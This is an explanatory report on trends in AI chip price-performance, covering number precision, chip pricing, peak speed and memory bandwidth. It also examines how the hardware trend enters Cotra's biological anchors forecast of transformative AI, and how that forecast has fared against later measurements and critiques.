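Zheng and colleagues report that price-performance grew 69% a year at each chip's lowest available precision, compared with 43% at a constant 16 bits. This suggests that about a third of the 69% growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, came from using fewer bits.

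Even a trend at a constant 16 bits includes jumps that can't happen again. Nvidia's GPUs had no FP16 hardware before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues used their FP32 speeds for the earlier years. FP16 hardware, and tensor cores a year later, then raised the measured speed about tenfold. Epoch AI separates tensor cores from ordinary cores and finds that 16-bit speed grew 36% a year, not 62%. Del Sozzo and colleagues defend counting them together, arguing that both compete for space on the same chip. Their method better describes what a buyer gained, but a forecaster who extends the resulting line assumes that inventions as valuable as the tensor core will keep arriving.

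Tensor cores brought a one-off gain in price-performance. In 2016, the P100 cost about $300 for each trillion 16-bit operations per second. A year later, the V100, which introduced tensor cores, cost $92 for the same performance. By 2024, the B200 had reduced this to $18, a fivefold improvement in seven years, or a doubling only about every three years. This later rate is based on only two chips, but it is much slower than the improvement from the P100 to the V100.

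Epoch AI's spending-weighted estimate is meant to correct for differences in precision by multiplying each chip's operations per second by the number of bits per operation. A chip that runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16 then gets the same score for both. But on newer chips, speed doesn't always double when the number of bits is halved. Del Sozzo and colleagues list the B300, which uses nearly the same GPU as the GB300, at 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits. Its score is therefore 56% higher at 4 bits than at 16.

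The 200-fold gain of the GB300 over the P100 seems to be based on this 4-bit speed. The B300 scores 184 times as high as the P100 at 4 bits but only 118 times as high at 16 bits. With the 16-bit figure and the same 5.5-fold price increase, the improvement in price-performance falls from 37-fold to about 21-fold, or from 49% to 41% a year. Developers often train models at higher precision than they use to run them, so the lower figure is probably more accurate for forecasting training compute.

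Smaller number formats leave little room for further progress. Common formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and a 4-bit number can be halved only twice more before a single bit is left. Each step also reduces accuracy. Epoch AI considers most of the easy gains used up by 2025. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends they measured will continue, because they expect diminishing returns both from smaller formats and from joining two pieces of silicon into one GPU, as Nvidia has begun to do.

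### Whose price

Nvidia usually doesn't publish official prices for its best data center GPUs, and large buyers negotiate their own. Del Sozzo and colleagues found prices for only 68 of their 102 GPUs. Even for the H100, Epoch AI uses a release price of $34,000 in one dataset, while another lists $30,000 for 2023 and $26,000 by 2025. Under the second set of prices, the H100's performance per inflation-adjusted dollar rose about 25% in under three years, although the chip itself didn't change.

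Measured price-performance also depends on the chip maker's profit margin. Epoch AI uses the price that Google paid its manufacturing partners for the TPU v6e, which Google designed for its own data centers, but the market price for Nvidia's GB300, which includes Nvidia's high margin. The TPU appears to offer 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300 at these prices, though an outside customer would probably have paid more than Google did. Epoch AI plans to adjust its TPU prices for sales to customers such as Anthropic. If Nvidia cut its margin under pressure from competitors, price-performance would jump even if the chips did not improve.

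Government policy can also change the average performance per dollar. The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US limits on exports to China, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. Buyers spent $4.4 billion on it in the first quarter of 2025, about a tenth of all spending on AI chips.

Most studies count only the price of the chip or the card that holds it. For its 2024 estimate, Epoch AI instead divided the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. This is closer to what a developer pays but still leaves out the rest of the data center.

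Inflation makes a smaller difference. The spending-weighted trend is 49% a year when adjusted for inflation and 45% when unadjusted. Del Sozzo and colleagues leave prices unadjusted, while Epoch AI's 2024 estimate uses a price index for the data industry. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses US consumer prices because they show what else the same money could have bought. For a forecast, consistency matters more than the choice of index. If training budgets are projected in unadjusted dollars, the hardware trend they are multiplied by needs to be unadjusted too.

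### Peak speed and memory bandwidth

All of these studies use the peak speeds that manufacturers publish. Nvidia calculates its figures at a clock speed its chips can sustain only for a limited time, and AI training typically achieves between 20% and 70% of the peak, according to Epoch AI. This share could fall over time, because chips' arithmetic speed has improved much faster than their data transfer speed.

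A chip has to fetch the numbers it works on from memory, and its memory bandwidth is how much data it can move per second. Epoch AI found that the bandwidth of AI chips doubled about every four years, while their speed doubled every 2.3 years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that bandwidth doubled every 3.4 years and FP16 speed every 1.43 years. The earliest GPU in their data, from 2007, could perform 4.5 operations in the time it took to fetch one byte, while the B300 can perform about 300. Unless a program uses each number many times after fetching it, most of the chip's arithmetic units sit idle.

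The gap is even wider per dollar. Bandwidth per dollar grew 8% a year, doubling about every nine years, compared with 41% for FP16 speed. In 2016 Nvidia began using high-bandwidth memory, which more than doubled bandwidth in one step, but this memory is expensive. By 2026 it made up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Because of these limits, Epoch AI introduced an index in November 2026 that also counts memory and communication between chips. It measures capacity for inference (running a trained model). Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips, so neither measures price-performance. But they show that FLOP/s can understate progress as well as overstate it, since chips can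 become much more useful for some work without a matching rise in peak speed.

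## How the hardware trend enters a forecast, and how the forecast has fared

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, forecast when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, her term for AI with an economic effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Cheaper hardware is one of three trends in her calculation, along with rising spending and better algorithms. She put a number on each, so the first few years of the forecast can now be checked.

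### Cotra's calculation

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) started by estimating how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. According to Epoch AI, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of compute is enough, and asked how much had gone into "training" it. Because that question has no single answer, she used six estimates, the biological anchors of the title.

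Three of the anchors assume a neural network that performs about 10^16 FLOP per second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. They differ in how long the network has to act before it becomes clear whether it did well. The median estimate for training is about 10^31 FLOP if that takes seconds or minutes, and about 10^38 if it takes years. The other three anchors are the computation a brain performs over a human lifetime (about 10^28 FLOP), the amount of information in the human genome (3 × 10^33) and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution (10^41). Cotra weighted the six and combined them into one probability distribution that spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

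For each year up to 2100, she then multiplied expected spending by FLOP per dollar to get the affordable compute, and compared it with the required compute:

required compute = requirement with 2020 methods / gain from algorithmic progress

The probability for a given year is the share of the distribution for which the affordable compute is at least as large as the required compute. Her inputs were:

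| Factor | Level in 2025 | Trend | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10^17 | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2.5 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP |
| Compute required | Depends on the anchor | Halves every 2 to 3.5 years | 100-fold to 100,000-fold reduction |

The blogger Scott Alexander summarized the results in 2022 in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. The probability that a developer could afford the necessary training run reached 10% in 2031, 50% in 2052 and nearly 80% at the end of the century. Cotra's own median for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050.

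### Why 2.5 years

Cotra chose a rate between two trends. From 2008 to 2018, price-performance had doubled only about every 3.5 years, which she thought probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing. But the faster trend before that had lasted much longer and had continued through more than one change of technology, so she saw no sense in extending the slower ten-year trend over a period several times as long. Hadshar quotes these passages in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, along with a remark that the A100, Nvidia's new AI chip in 2020, fitted a doubling time of 2 to 2.5 years better than one of 3.5.

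Cotra also listed possible sources of a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years. According to the summary in *Transformative AI and Compute*, better transistors, the subject of Moore's law in its strict sense, contribute a factor of only 3. Chips designed for deep learning contribute a factor of 6, about 3 from moving data more efficiently and 2 from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones. The remaining factor of 8 comes from lower costs. For example, buyers can use each chip for longer if chips improve more slowly.

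A 144-fold gain in 20 years is a doubling every 2.8 years, slightly slower than the rate she assumed. To keep the trend going after that, she relied on improvements nobody had yet foreseen and on new technologies such as optical computing.

The ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per dollar is 2.5 million times the 2025 level, or about 21 doublings. At a constant 2.5 years per doubling, hardware would reach the ceiling around 2078, but in the model growth slows as it approaches the limit. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* points out that once hardware and algorithms have both reached their limits, affordable compute grows only as fast as GDP.

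Cotra called her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the semiconductor industry's own forecasts nor interviewed any hardware experts. She thought the trend was most plausible until about 2040.

### The slope and the level

Cotra's projected rate of hardware improvement has held up well. In 2022, Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* found a doubling time of 2.46 years, almost exactly Cotra's figure. Epoch AI measured a faster rate for 2023 to 2025, a doubling every 1.7 years, but over five years this would change price-performance by less than a factor of two.

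Her estimate for 2025 was too low, and in 2022 she raised it almost tenfold, to 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar, for three reasons. She had used the V100 as her reference chip, but the A100 offered two to three times as much performance per dollar. She had used ordinary rental prices, but big companies paid two to three times less. Utilization had also risen from about a third to about a half. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by a factor of 6 to 13.5.

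Hadshar considered the revised figure more accurate, based on an Epoch AI estimate of GPU price-performance. Actual training runs suggest it was too high. Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP for around $500 million, or about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, which is similar to the result of the earlier H100 example. By this measure, Cotra's first estimate was 2.5 times too low and her revision almost 4 times too high. An H100 would come close to the revised figure only if it ran at full speed for three years and its owner paid for nothing but the card.

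Two errors in the original forecast also largely cancelled out. Cotra expected the largest run in 2025 to cost $1 billion, twice what Grok 4 cost, but each dollar bought 2.5 times as much compute as she expected. Her inputs imply a run of 4 × 10^26 FLOP, only 20% below the actual figure.

Even a tenfold error in the level would not have changed her conclusion much. Each of the three trends in the model doubles or halves about every 2.5 years, so together they amount to a factor of ten in less than three years.

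### How much depends on hardware

Changing the growth rates has a larger effect. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, answered questions about AI hardware and spending. Hadshar put the median answers of the 31 or 32 who responded into Cotra's model. Under these answers, FLOP per dollar would double every 4.1 years instead of 2.5, and spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years, starting from $35 million in 2024. The chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%, and the median date moved from 2050 to about 2090.

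Most of this shift comes from spending. By 2050, the slower hardware trend gives one-fifteenth as much compute per dollar as Cotra's. But the superforecasters' answers imply that the largest training run in 2050 will cost about $300 million, less than Grok 4 cost in 2025, while Cotra expected hundreds of billions. Their hardware numbers have problems too. One team noted that five of its eight forecasters had relied on faulty data, and that many had used an outdated Wikipedia article. The exercise is therefore useful for testing how sensitive the model is to its inputs, but it is a poor reason to believe the 2090 date. The superforecasters also did not accept the model itself, giving transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gives about 35%.

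Matthew Barnett objected in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* that Cotra had used single numbers for these trends instead of ranges. For hardware, this hides a moderate amount of uncertainty. Doubling times of 2 and 3.5 years give results that differ about 40-fold by 2050, or 1.6 orders of magnitude, while the distribution of required compute spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

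The blogger nostalgebraist made a more basic objection. He argued that Cotra's elaborate model was mainly a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. If it does, developers will eventually have enough compute for almost any anchor. He supported this by changing only the hardware input:

| Further hardware improvement | Chance of affordability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
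| About 860-fold | 52% |
| About 9-million-fold | 78% |

More than half of the 78% depends on hardware progress. But those 44 percentage points require seven orders of magnitude of improvement, about six points for each. Nostalgebraist's objection is strong for forecasts to 2100 and much weaker for the next decade or two, because Cotra's trend adds only about 1.2 orders of magnitude per decade.

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) that continued hardware progress was only one of many background assumptions, and that the model was useful once one accepted them. He also expected human-level AI to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, in which case the assumption would hardly matter.

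*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a response on the forum LessWrong, rejects the method itself. It argues that a chain of rough guesses works if each is off by about a factor of two. The errors partly cancel, so five such guesses typically give a result within a factor of five. But the chain fails if one guess concerns something the forecaster doesn't understand. The response cites the evolution anchor as a sign of this problem, since over 90% of the computation that anchor counts took place in nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that the most plausible one alone gives nearly the same date.

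Extrapolation works for the hardware input because forecasters had decades of price data, and Cotra's hardware forecast came within a factor of three. There is no such record for the compute required for transformative AI, and good hardware forecasts are not evidence that the anchors used to estimate that requirement are right.

The response also argues that AI progress has sped up because developers now let models use more compute when answering, which a forecast based on training compute does not count. Alexander thinks this change is too small to explain much of Cotra's error.

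### The error in algorithmic progress

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's model to include AI systems that speed up AI research. In 2025 John Crox updated Davidson's model with growth rates measured by Epoch AI, and Alexander used the comparison between the original estimates and the measured rates to judge Cotra's forecast as well. Alexander found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on hardware and spending but far too low on algorithmic progress. They expected algorithmic efficiency to grow by a factor of 1.3 each year, but the measured factor was 3.

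In Alexander's figures, effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithms) grew 10.7× a year instead of the expected 3.6×. Training compute alone grew 3.6× a year instead of the expected 2.8×. Faster algorithmic progress than expected therefore accounts for about three quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude.

Crox's own figures are further apart, at about 12× measured and 2.5× expected. The measured values differ because Crox used a growth rate of 4 to 5× a year for training compute, while Alexander's 3.6× is the product of separate estimates for spending, hardware and the length of training runs. With Crox's numbers, algorithms account for only about half of the error.

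Crox's 2.5× is close to the roughly 2.3× that Cotra's inputs give for the years after 2025. But for the years before 2025, she expected spending to double every six months, which, with cheaper hardware, implied that training compute would grow about 5.3× a year. Epoch AI has measured 5× a year since 2020, so nearly all of her error so far was in algorithms. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year, her much slower trend after 2025 will become a second large error.

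Crox's update moved the date at which AI could automate the whole economy from about 2040 to about 2030. Alexander credits this change to Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone moved the date only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which greatly reduced the estimated compute needed for full automation.

Cotra had spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of her model. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years because she expected slower progress on a broad goal than on a single benchmark that researchers could target directly. She should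 have shortened it instead, and even the original 16 months implies that efficiency grows only 1.7× a year. According to Alexander, later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet.

Cotra's limits on algorithmic progress were also too tight for a pace of 3× a year. At that pace, a 100-fold gain takes just over four years and a 100,000-fold gain about ten and a half, but she allowed these amounts for the whole period to 2100.

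The gap between hardware progress and overall progress is even larger for the price of using AI. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published in September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Hardware performance per dollar rises 49% a year, which cuts the cost of a fixed amount of computation by only a third annually. Hardware therefore accounts for about 16% of the 13-fold decline, measured in orders of magnitude. The estimate covers the cost of running models, not training them.

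### When spending levels off

Spending on training cannot grow faster than the economy forever, and once it levels off, training compute grows only about as fast as hardware improves.

Cotra's model includes this slowdown. If spending starts at $1 billion in 2025 and doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches 1% of US GDP in the late 2040s. Until then, training compute grows about 1.7× a year. After that, it grows about 1.36× a year because hardware gets cheaper and the economy grows 3% a year, until hardware reaches its own ceiling.

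At the current pace, the slowdown would come much sooner. If the cost of the largest run keeps rising 3.5× a year from Grok 4's $500 million, it will reach 1% of US GDP around 2030. Crox also thought compute could keep growing at its recent rate only until about then, and built a gradual slowdown into his update. He slowed algorithmic progress too, though only half as much, in case the supply of AI researchers also grows more slowly.

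If algorithms instead kept improving 3× a year, effective compute would still grow about 4× a year after spending levelled off, compared with 15× at today's rates. But a forecast that depends on much more physical compute would become very sensitive to the hardware trend. At 5× a year, physical compute grows a thousandfold in just over four years. With spending growing only 3% a year, the same increase would take about 22 years if price-performance doubles every 2.5 years, and about 35 years if the doubling time is the superforecasters' figure of 4.1 years.
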